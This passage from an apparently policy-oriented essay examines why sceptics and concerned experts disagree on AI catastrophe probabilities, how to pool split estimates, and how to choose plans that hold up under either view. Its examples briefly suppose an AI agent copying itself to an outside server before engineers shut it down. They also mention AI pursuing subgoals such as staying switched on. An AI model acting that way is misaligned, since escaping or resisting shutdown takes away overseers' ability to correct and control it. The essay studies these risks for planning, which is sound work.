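instead of 11.8%. If the person who averages 30% thinks in the same way, with 50% and 10% as the two possibilities, their answer rises from 0.07% to 0.8%. Both estimates go up, and the gap between them falls from 160-fold to 35-fold.

Multiplication is still correct if every figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. It is hard to imagine that world properly, and the superforecasters may not have managed it. When they estimated the whole chain directly, they said 1%, five times the product of their answers for the individual steps. (Some of that difference may be arithmetic, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of everyone's products.) Carlsmith's own figure seems less vulnerable to this problem, because a three-premise version of his argument also gives about 5%, although he had tried to keep the two versions consistent. Soares's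 figure fell only from 77% to 69% when he went from three steps to six. The number of steps therefore explains little of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can't by itself explain why experts form two separate camps. As titotal points out, multiplying many independent errors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which has a single wide peak on a logarithmic scale. That fits the broad spread of estimates among AI researchers in general. For two camps to form, something has to make each person's answers lean the same way, high or low, on several steps at once.

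### What to compare AI with

Rosenberg and colleagues saw a likely reason for the disagreement in the participants' discussions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Someone who expects slow change will also expect people to have time to notice failures, pass laws and recover from accidents, so this starting point lowers their estimate for nearly every step.

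Karger gave figures that fit this account in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. The sceptics saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or high costs, while the concerned put the chance at 4%. The concerned were also more confident that human well-being would be high if humanity survived, whereas the sceptics expected a more mediocre future with powerful AI. The sceptics therefore expect less dramatic results in both directions, rather than simply being more optimistic.

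The difference may extend beyond AI. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk to humanity tended to give high estimates for others. Karger suspects that some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient. He would like to test this by asking people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If the answers predicted views on AI, technical evidence about AI would probably not be enough to resolve the disagreement.

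Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted for predicting the future. A commenter on their online summary objected that nobody can call this a difference in worldview without checking whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another commenter suggested that the difference follows from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. That seems plausible, and it would make the difference a result of the disagreement instead of a cause.

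Each comparison has a weakness. People design AI systems, choose how to train them and decide which ones to keep, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. The record of slow change comes from a world without machines that could do research, and it could not have included a human extinction, because nobody would have survived to study it.

More data may not settle which comparison is better. titotal gives the example of terrorism where, unlike with advanced AI, researchers had a clear statistical trend to extend. They found it in the number of deaths from over 13,000 attacks across 50 years. Extending the trend to human extinction gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorism causes it in the next 50 years. But this assumes a pattern observed over three orders of magnitude continues for another seven, and a slight bend in the trend line would make the answer a thousand times smaller.

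Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by subjective judgement. They say all three require the two people to share basic assumptions that neither can prove. This is a good account of why the camps fail to persuade each other, but a government that refuses to use any number still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and in doing so it treats the risk as large or small.

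People also differ in how they estimate risks they know very little about. titotal imagines a man who gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years because a lower number would feel overconfident. Geologists' figures imply about 1 in 14,000. Other people treat ignorance as a reason to give an estimate close to zero, which can be just as wrong for something with no geological record. A planner can check advisers for both habits by asking them about a few obscure hazards with known rates. The planner can also ask which past cases each adviser compares AI to, since a comparison is much easier to examine than a bare probability.

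### One incident, two lessons

Suppose an AI agent copies itself to an outside server and engineers shut it down within an hour. One person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks a contained incident like this is twice as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. Another puts the chance at 1% and thinks the incident is only half as likely in that case, because it shows that safeguards work. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's prior odds by this ratio:

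- 0.20/0.80 × 2 = 0.5, which is a probability of 33%
- 0.01/0.99 × ½ = 0.005, which is a probability of 0.5%

Both people have followed the rule correctly, and the same news has moved their estimates further apart. If they had agreed on the ratio of 2, the sceptic's estimate would have risen to 2%.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), by the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, explains when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the meaning of the evidence depends on another question they disagree on.

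In the AI case, that question could be how often harmless systems misbehave. Suppose both people think engineers would contain 45% of incidents if AI were on course for catastrophe and 90% if it weren't. The concerned person expects an incident with 80% probability in the dangerous case but only 20% in the safe one. The sceptic thinks ordinary bugs make an incident 60% likely in either case. Their ratios are then

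- concerned: (80% × 45%) / (20% × 90%) = 2
- sceptic: (60% × 45%) / (60% × 90%) = ½

Experts with low and high estimates of risk agree completely about containment. They could settle the rest of their disagreement by studying how often AI systems break rules because of ordinary faults, which is much easier to investigate than the chance of catastrophe.

Something similar happens with other technologies. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous published experiments in which supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had not led to disaster. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, opponents focused on the breakdowns themselves, and both sides became more convinced of their original views.

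Soares and Carlsmith have a related disagreement about how society would react to an AI disaster. Soares expects people to waste almost any warning. He pointed to COVID, which did trillions of dollars of damage, and predicted that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, both much smaller disasters. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he expected research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares accepted that such an event might be enough, but thought it very unlikely, because few AI systems would be capable of that much harm and no more.

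In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that reasonable people can drift apart in a predictable direction when evidence is hard to interpret. Someone trying to complete P_A_ET who finds PLANET knows that a word exists. If they find nothing, they may have missed a word, so they can't be sure how much confidence to lose. On average, Dorst argues, people who search for words can reasonably become more confident that there is one. Looking for flaws in an argument works the same way. Sceptics who mainly look for flaws in the case for danger, and worriers who mainly look for flaws in the case for safety, will each find real ones and move further apart.

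None of this proves that the AI camps are being rational. People may also wait until they have seen an incident and then interpret it in whatever way suits them. Both camps said in the 2023 collaboration that they would become more worried if evaluators found certain dangerous abilities in AI models, so they don't read all evidence in opposite ways. A planner should therefore ask advisers in advance how likely an incident would be if AI were dangerous and how likely if it weren't, and write down the answers. To counter the effect Dorst describes, the planner can pay each adviser to look for flaws in their own side's case.

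### Who knows the arguments

Perhaps many sceptics have never encountered the arguments for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The people who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

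Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. The link is also weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Most of that correlation could even come from the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample (ten people at most) and were far less likely than anyone else to call the risks overstated. That would happen if they also rated their knowledge of the term about two points higher than the others did on the five-point scale.

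Field also tested whether reading would change participants' opinions by giving each of them a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A short passage is a weak test of what months of study might do, and the 2023 collaboration is a better one. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that its sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet the sceptics still put the risk at 0.12%. Ignorance may explain an ordinary machine-learning researcher's low estimate, but it can't explain the low estimates of committed sceptics.

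Some superforecasters may fall in between. A participant in the 2022 tournament commented under Carlsmith's post that most of the superforecasters there had not engaged with the arguments in any depth, and that there was barely any arguing in the participant's own subgroup. This is one person's impression, but it gives planners some reason to doubt that the tournament's low figures resulted from four months of debate.

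Field describes the experts as holding one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The survey shows that certain beliefs go together, but this doesn't establish that the experts form two separate groups. The average answer on whether risks are overstated was close to neutral, at 3.13 on a five-point scale. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both.

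A planner can reduce unfamiliarity with little effort by briefing advisers on both sides' best arguments and asking for their estimates before and after the briefing. Both sides need it, because the safety researchers in Field's study knew less than other experts about some standard machine-learning concepts.

### Workplaces, friends and funders

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked about AI that automates AI research, not about extinction. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

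People at the companies said their leaders raised the possibility of self-improving AI and encouraged staff to discuss it, while a PhD student said academics who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described criticism as a way of showing that one knows enough. The two groups also drew opposite lessons from the history of their field. Academics remembered decades of unmet promises about AI, while a former company researcher remembered years of confident objections that had "just turned out to be false".

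The disagreement could have several causes. People who already believe in rapid progress may choose to join the companies, as some participants suggested. Working there may also change people's minds, because they see new systems early. And companies may exaggerate what their AI will do because they have to impress investors, while academics have to impress sceptical reviewers. The best way to tell these causes apart would be to track people's views as they change jobs. The study included four former company researchers, who had mixed views, but that is too few people to show much.

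Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample can't show how common these views are. The findings are also more about the speed of progress than about danger. In Field's earlier survey, industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Most of those industry staff probably didn't work at the leading AI companies, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who expects fast progress is worried by it.

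The concerned camp has its own social circle. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he is too. titotal describes how an estimate can spread through such a group. A prominent thinker suggests 5%, others anchor on it or defer to it, and soon 5% looks like the moderate consensus. If the first person had said 0.1%, the group might have settled on that instead.

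Influences like these can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that it is false. They do make it unwise to count heads. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of r, averaging their estimates removes only as much error as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. Ten colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two independent advisers. A planner will learn more from one person at each of five different kinds of institution than from another five people at the same laboratory.

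### When equals disagree

Some philosophers think the disagreement should shrink even if nobody finds new evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't hold different probabilities if they start from the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They don't need to exchange their evidence, because the estimates carry enough information.

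The participants in the 2023 collaboration knew one another's estimates fairly well and still disagreed, so they must have failed to meet at least one of the other conditions. Nobody applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but the more obvious failure is that they had different priors, because some began with the history of slow change and others with the extinction of the mammoths.

David Christensen and Adam Elga argue for a similar requirement without Aumann's strict conditions. Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who each work out one person's equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to trust their own answer more, so he concludes that both should become much less confident and give the two answers about equal weight. Elga argues more generally that people should give an adviser who disagrees with them as much weight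 as they would have before learning of the disagreement.

In the restaurant bill case, the friends can judge each other by years of correct sums. The camps have no such record on AI catastrophe, so they have to judge each other by their views on related questions, such as how well governments cope with new dangers, and they disagree about those too. Elga himself recognises this problem in moral and political disputes, where each person thinks the other is wrong about so many connected issues that neither regards the other as an equal.

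Carlsmith faced this problem when the superforecasters gave a 1% probability to an argument he had put at 5%. He moved somewhat towards their estimate, recognising that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. He didn't move far because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their skill on such long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

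The size of that change depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose he had started at 10%, had seen an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than him, and would have risen to 14% if they hadn't. His two possible estimates must average 10%, so the lower result should take him to 9%:

0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%

Sceptics can use the same reasoning to justify barely changing their estimates when another safety researcher gives a high one, since they expected that too. Each camp can therefore keep nearly the same view without obviously breaking any rule of reasoning. A planner with no firm view has less reason to discount either camp than the camps have to discount each other.

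### Choosing a remedy

The evidence suggests that committed sceptics and worriers disagree mostly because they start from different comparisons, which their friends and colleagues help to reinforce. Among AI researchers in general, unfamiliarity and loose wording probably matter more. A planner can use a fairly short questionnaire to find out which causes apply to a particular group of advisers.

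| Cause of the gap | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate differences on many steps | Advisers' direct estimates differ greatly, but their answers on each step do not | Clearer definitions, with a separate estimate for each step |
| Different values | The gap shrinks when the question describes an outcome without calling it a catastrophe | Clearer definitions for the forecast; none for the values |
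| Different starting comparisons | Advisers who give high estimates for AI also give high ones for unrelated risks | None soon, so the plan has to allow for both views |
| Opposite readings of the same evidence | Advisers disagree in advance about what an incident would show | More data on the question that separates them, such as how often harmless systems misbehave |
| Unfamiliarity | Estimates change after a briefing | A briefing on both sides' arguments, then a second round of estimates |
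| Sorting by workplace and friends | An adviser's employer or social circle predicts the answer | Better sampling |

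## Combining split estimates, or keeping them apart

Even after clearer definitions and briefings, an analyst may be left with estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Most decision-makers will then ask for one figure. An opinion pooling rule, which combines several people's probabilities into one, can always produce it. But the well-known rules give results ranging from 0.03% to 10% for these two estimates, because each rule suits a different kind of disagreement.

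### One pair of estimates, many answers

The plain average, or linear pool, is

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%

Nearly all of the average comes from the concerned person's estimate. If the sceptic's estimate dropped from 0.12% to zero, the average would only fall to 10%.

The main alternative is to average on the log-odds scale, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

- sceptic's odds: 0.0012 / 0.9988 = 0.0012
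- concerned person's odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- geometric mean: √(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173
- as a probability: 0.0173 / 1.0173 = 1.7%

(The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves is about 1.5%. Using odds is better, because the same calculation on the two chances of *avoiding* catastrophe gives 89.4%, and 1.5% and 89.4% don't add up to 100%.)

The two rules give answers that differ by a factor of six, and neither rule is neutral. A weighted average would come to 1.7% only if the analyst gave the sceptic 92% of the weight.

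The geometric mean also fails if anyone answers 0%, since a single zero makes the result zero. About one in twenty or more AI researchers must have given that answer to AI Impacts' general extinction question, because the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

The median works badly when two camps are equal in size. If ten people say 0.12% and ten say 20%, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, or 10.06%. Adding one person to either camp moves the median to that camp's answer, 0.12% or 20%. In the 2023 collaboration, the median of all 22 final estimates would be about 2.2%, halfway between the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned camp (2.4%). That figure depends on those two people and on the organisers' decision to recruit eleven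 for each side.

Weighting people by their track record doesn't help much here, because nobody has a record on catastrophe itself. The choice of weights also affects the geometric mean of odds more than the plain average. If the concerned person gets twice the sceptic's weight, the plain average is 13.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.0%. If the sceptic gets twice the weight, they are 6.7% and 0.7%. That is a twofold difference for the plain average and a nearly sixfold difference for the geometric mean.

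### What the two people already share

An example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows why no single rule for combining estimates is always right. A coin will be flipped tomorrow, and its chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Two experts each see one earlier flip of the coin land heads, so each puts the chance of heads tomorrow at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also 2/3, and any kind of averaging will give it. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the right answer is 3/4.

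Forecasters allow for separate evidence by extremising, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than one to push the pooled estimate away from 50%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, note that this has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. A factor of 1.5 lowers our pooled estimate from 1.7% to 0.23%, and a factor of 2 lowers it to 0.03%, a quarter of the sceptic's estimate.

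Extremising is hard to justify for the 2023 collaboration. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because each member's forecast already uses most of the available information. Participants in the collaboration had argued for eight weeks, so they probably had little evidence they hadn't already shared.

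*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) treats another person's probability as evidence. Suppose you think someone's chance of reporting a probability q is proportional to q if the event will happen, and to 1 − q if it won't. By Bayes' rule, you should then multiply your odds by theirs. Two doctors who are 97% and 96% sure of the same judgement should both move to over 99.8%, because it would be very surprising for both to be so wrong.

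For our pair, the rule gives odds of 0.0012 × 0.25 = 0.0003, or 0.03%. A sceptic who hears a 20% estimate should therefore become less worried, which is absurd. It happens because the simple rule counts any estimate below 50% as evidence against the event. Easwaran and colleagues have a correction for people who share background knowledge, such as friends in Southern California who all know that 80% of days are sunny. The analyst divides out the odds that both people started from:

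combined odds = (sceptic's odds × concerned person's odds) / shared starting odds

If both people started from a 1% risk, the rule gives a combined estimate of 2.9%. Starting from 5% gives 0.6%, and starting from 0.1% gives 23%, which is higher than either person's estimate. The result depends mostly on a shared starting point, which the two camps don't seem to have, so the rule doesn't suit this case. Easwaran and colleagues offer it as a useful shortcut that won't suit every case.

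That leaves the plain average and the geometric mean of odds. Tammet and colleagues explain that the plain average is correct when one of several alternative cases applies and each estimate is right for its own case. The committed camps fit this description fairly well, since the history of slow change either is a good guide to AI or isn't. A planner who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely should put the overall risk at about 10%. The geometric mean is better when people have read the same evidence somewhat differently, which is closer to the situation of AI researchers in general.

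The sceptic could not accept equal weights as a compromise. If the sceptic agrees that the concerned view would imply a 20% risk but still estimates 0.12%, the sceptic gives that view at most a 0.6% chance of being right. Equal weights give it 50%, so a planner who uses them disagrees with the sceptic almost completely.

### What each rule preserves

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, had already sorted a large literature of competing rules into a taxonomy. The usual way to choose among them is to list the properties that a good rule should have. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare the three main families. Leaving aside rules that simply copy one person, the results are:

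| Property | Plain average | Geometric mean | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone agrees on all the probabilities, the group adopts them | Yes | Yes | No |
| The group's probability for an event depends only on individuals' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
| News that everyone receives has the same effect before or after pooling | No | Yes | No |
| News that one person receives has the same effect before or after pooling | No | No | Yes |
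| Events that everyone considers unrelated stay unrelated | No | No | No |

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the arithmetic average, weighted or unweighted, is the only rule with both of the first two properties. Dietrich and List think it can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not a good way to find the truth. To find the truth, they prefer the geometric mean when people have the same information, and multiplication when they have different information.

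These failures can be large. Suppose both people learn something that is ten times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it is not. If the analyst averages their estimates before updating, the combined estimate is 53%. If each person updates first, they reach 1.2% and 71%, which average 36%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 15% in either order.

The geometric mean has a different weakness. Suppose the analyst splits "no catastrophe" into slow and fast AI progress, and the sceptic puts the chance of slow progress at 90% while the concerned person puts it at 10%. When the analyst pools all three outcomes, the combined risk of catastrophe rises from 1.7% to 2.7%, although neither person has changed their estimate of it. Someone who wanted a higher or lower figure could get it by choosing how to divide up the other outcomes.

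Under every rule in the table, events that each expert treats as independent can stop being independent once the estimates are combined. This matters for arguments with several steps. In the earlier example, one person gave each of six steps a 70% chance and the other gave each step 30%. The average of their overall estimates is 5.9%, but if the analyst averages their answers for each step first, every step becomes 50% and the product is only 1.6%. A planner should therefore ask whether the analyst pooled the steps or the final answers.

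Even the first property, respect for unanimous opinion, can mislead an analyst. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both then report that an even number of white draws (none or two) is unlikely. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, because the other person probably drew a black one. An observer who hears both reports can infer that both draws were white, so the event that both people called unlikely has certainly happened.

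### A figure that neither side believes

A single figure can hide the fact that experts disagree. A minister who hears "10%" will naturally assume that most experts' estimates are close to 10%, and may think that a little more research would settle the exact figure.

Decision-makers can also use a pooled figure without realising it. Kauk put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how the models were trained, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. An official who has a chatbot draft a risk briefing should check that it includes the spread of human opinion.

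Pooling also removes information that a planner needs to judge whether support for a measure is solid. Mongin describes a small, traditional country considering a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and habits that will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others want it for convenience and expect it to leave the way of life they love almost unchanged. Everyone is in favour, but each group would be dismayed if the other's forecast came true. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

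Two officials could support an AI licensing law equally while expecting different results from it. The concerned official hopes and expects that it will slow AI down, but thinks an ineffective law would be worse than none because it would create false confidence. The sceptical official expects the law to reassure the public without having much effect on AI, and would strongly object to a real slowdown.

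| | Value if the law slows AI | Value if it doesn't | Chance that it slows AI | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned official | +4 | −10 | 80% | +1.2 |
| Sceptical official | −10 | +4 | 20% | +1.2 |
| Average of the two | −3 | −3 | 50% | −3 |

Both officials vote for the law, but an analyst who averages their beliefs and their values will conclude that it does harm whatever happens. The same conflict can arise with other numbers. Mongin cites a theorem showing that an observer with one set of probabilities and one set of values can't, in general, respect every unanimous preference without copying somebody's beliefs or values.

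Mongin's conclusion seems too strong for ordinary politics, where people often support the same measure for different reasons. Such agreement is harmless when each supporter would still want the measure if the other side's forecast were correct. It is dangerous when they would not, as with these two officials.

### Reporting both peaks

An analyst can keep the two estimates apart by reporting a mixture, such as "a 50% chance that the risk is about 0.12%, and a 50% chance that it is about 20%". For a single bet on whether catastrophe happens, this is equivalent to a single estimate of 10.06%. The mixture helps when new evidence arrives, because the analyst can change the weights as well as the estimates.

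The news in this example is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned person gave that news a higher probability than the sceptic did, by a ratio of 2.8 to 1.01, so the weight on the concerned view should rise from 50% to 73%. The weighted average of their updated estimates, 1.2% and 71%, is then 53%, the same as if the estimates had been pooled before updating. The plain average gave 36% only because it kept the weights at 50% after the concerned person had predicted the news better.

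Whether a mixture has two peaks depends on how unsure each person is. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for combining experts' beliefs, measures overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical) and warns that pooling may hide a genuine disagreement when the overlap is low. Suppose each person's uncertainty is a bell curve on the log-odds scale. The overlap between our two estimates is about 0.07 if the standard deviation is half a tenfold step, but about 0.5 if it is a whole tenfold step, which makes the disagreement much less stark. The analyst therefore has to ask for ranges as well as best estimates.

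Another way to keep both views is to report a set of probabilities without weights, an approach covered in the survey *Opinion Pooling*. The planner then works out what each measure would achieve if the risk is 0.12% and if it is 20%, without having to decide which camp is more likely to be right. This suits a committee whose members will never agree on weights.

The weakness of using a set of probabilities is that anyone can widen it. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave answers from 0% to 100%, and a set that includes every probability gives a planner no information. The analyst therefore needs a rule for which estimates to include, such as using only the median of each camp, and should choose it before seeing the estimates.

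### How economists pooled the discount rate

Economists have faced a similar problem with the discount rate, the percentage by which costs and benefits count for less with each year of delay. £1 in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5%, so the rate largely determines how much it makes sense to spend on preventing climate change. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) used the opinions of 2,160 economists on the right rate, which ranged from −3% to 27%.

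Weitzman averaged the present values that the rates imply, not the rates themselves. If one economist says 1% and another says 7%, the pooled rate R for a benefit H years away satisfies

e^(−RH) = ½ × e^(−0.01H) + ½ × e^(−0.07H)

This gives 4% for next year, 2.8% for 30 years, 1.7% for a century and 1.2% for 400 years. The pooled rate falls because, at 7%, the distant future is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the economist who said 1%. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls the very long-run result a "dictatorship of the patient". The concerned person similarly dominates the plain average of 0.12% and 20%.

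Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively Gamma Discounting*, pointed out that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. He had asked what real interest rate "should be used" for climate projects. Some economists may have answered with an ethical view about what we owe to later generations. In that case, asking more of them gives a better picture of the disagreement but does nothing to shrink it, and a rate that falls steeply over time is defensible. Others may have been forecasting future interest rates. Forecasting errors tend to cancel out, so the pooled rate is

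R = average forecast − (variance of the forecasts × H) / (2 × number of independent experts)

With many independent experts, the last term is almost zero and the rate barely falls. Freeman and Groom found that even if the 2,160 replies held only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would still be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. The estimated damage from a tonne of carbon was three times as high under Weitzman's method. By then, the British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments were recommending rates that decline over time. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016) later showed that no standard account of social preferences generally supports the rule.

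A later survey, *Discounting Disentangled*, asked experts about each component of the discount rate and which rates they would find acceptable. The experts disagreed about methods and best estimates, but more than three quarters could accept 2%. Philosophers also support 2%, but Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found important differences behind the agreement, so it may be a case of spurious unanimity.

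People seem to disagree about AI risk mostly over facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces about 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk to people's models of cause and effect, and another 26% to forecasts. Values account for about 16% of the points of disagreement, roughly the same as their share of the premises people argue from.

Errors within each camp are probably correlated, so they may not cancel out even if the analyst asks many people. For now, much of this factual disagreement is as hard to resolve as an ethical one.

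Whether losing power would be a catastrophe is an ethical question that still needs separate treatment. The plain average of Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 0.2% is 2.6%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.0%. Without the premise that losing power would be a catastrophe, the estimates are 5.4% and 0.5%, the plain average is about 3%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.7%. The choice of rule then matters less, and the minister or board that has to answer for the value judgement makes it.

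### What to give a decision-maker

1. Define the event without calling it good or bad, and give it a date. "AI systems permanently take control from nearly all of humanity by 2100" is better than "an AI catastrophe".
2. Ask each adviser for a best estimate, a range, and the figures they could accept as a planning assumption.
3. Plot the answers. If they form one peak, report the median and the spread.
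4. If they form two, give each camp's median and range first, with the number of people, how the organisers chose them, and each side's main reason.
5. Put any pooled figures underneath, using at least two rules, and state the weights.
6. For each proposed measure, record what its supporters expect it to do, and whether they would still support it if they were wrong about that.

For the 2023 collaboration, the main entry could read: "Eleven sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1% (range 0.0001% to 2%). Eleven concerned participants put it at about 20% (range 2.4% to 55%). The organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the even split is not evidence of how common each view is. With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 10% using a plain average and 1.7% using the geometric mean of odds."

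A decision-maker who insists on a single figure can choose the weight personally. If w is the chance that the concerned camp is right, the overall risk is

0.12% + w × 19.88%

Each extra ten percentage points of weight given to the concerned camp raises the combined estimate of risk by about two points. A minister who plans on a risk of 5% is giving that camp about a quarter of the weight, and should be able to explain why.

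## Choosing a plan that holds up whichever camp is right

Ministers have to choose a plan whether or not they have settled on a probability. They can start by working out how much would be lost under each plan in each kind of future. The exact probability may then matter less than it seemed, because the same plan is often best across a wide range of estimates.

### Three plans and two worlds

Suppose a government is choosing among three plans. Under Wait, it does nothing special about advanced AI. Under Prepare, it improves its ability to notice and withstand an AI disaster. Under Restrict, it tightly limits who may develop the most powerful systems. The outcome is then either manageable or severe. The losses below are invented, and 100 stands for the damage from a severe outcome that nobody prepared for.

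| Plan | Loss if AI stays manageable | Loss if AI turns severe |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare | 2 | 40 |
| Restrict | 20 | 25 |

If p is the chance of the severe world, the expected losses are

- Wait: 100p
- Prepare: 2(1 − p) + 40p = 2 + 38p
- Restrict: 20(1 − p) + 25p = 20 + 5p

Wait and Prepare have equal expected losses at p = 2/62, or about 3.2%. Prepare and Restrict have equal expected losses at p = 18/33, or about 54.5%. Between those two values, Prepare has the lowest expected loss.

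The two pooled estimates from the 2023 collaboration fall on opposite sides of the lower threshold. Prepare loses less at 10%, the plain average (5.8, against 10 for Wait), but Wait loses less at 1.7%, the geometric mean of the odds (1.7, against 2.6 for Prepare). The choice of policy therefore depends on the averaging rule. A minister torn between 10% and 40% does not need to choose between them, since Prepare is best at both.

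With these losses, Restrict isn't the best plan at the concerned camp's median of 20% either, since Prepare loses 9.6, Wait 20 and Restrict 21. The most worried participant, at 55%, would favor Restrict only slightly. A high probability of disaster doesn't justify a burdensome plan if a much less burdensome one prevents most of the damage.

The p in these formulas is the chance that the threat from AI turns out to be severe whatever the government does, and the plan affects only how much damage follows. Survey answers differ slightly from p because people who forecast a catastrophe have already allowed for the precautions they expect governments to take. A planner should ask advisers for p directly and expect somewhat higher numbers than the surveys give.

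### Judging plans without a probability

A planner who distrusts every probability can compare the worst loss under each plan. These are 100, 40 and 25, so the planner would choose Restrict. This rule's weakness is that it ignores the manageable world. The planner would accept a sure loss of 20 there even if the chance of the severe world were one in a billion, and only proof that the severe world is impossible could change the decision.

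Regret is a fairer measure. It is the loss from the chosen plan minus the loss from the plan that would have been best given what happened.

| Plan | Regret if manageable | Regret if severe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Prepare | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Restrict | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The minimax-regret rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which is Prepare. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (2025) favours this rule because a plan with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every possible world. The worst-case rule leads to a different choice here because it counts each plan's full loss in the severe world, including 25 units that no plan on the list could have avoided.

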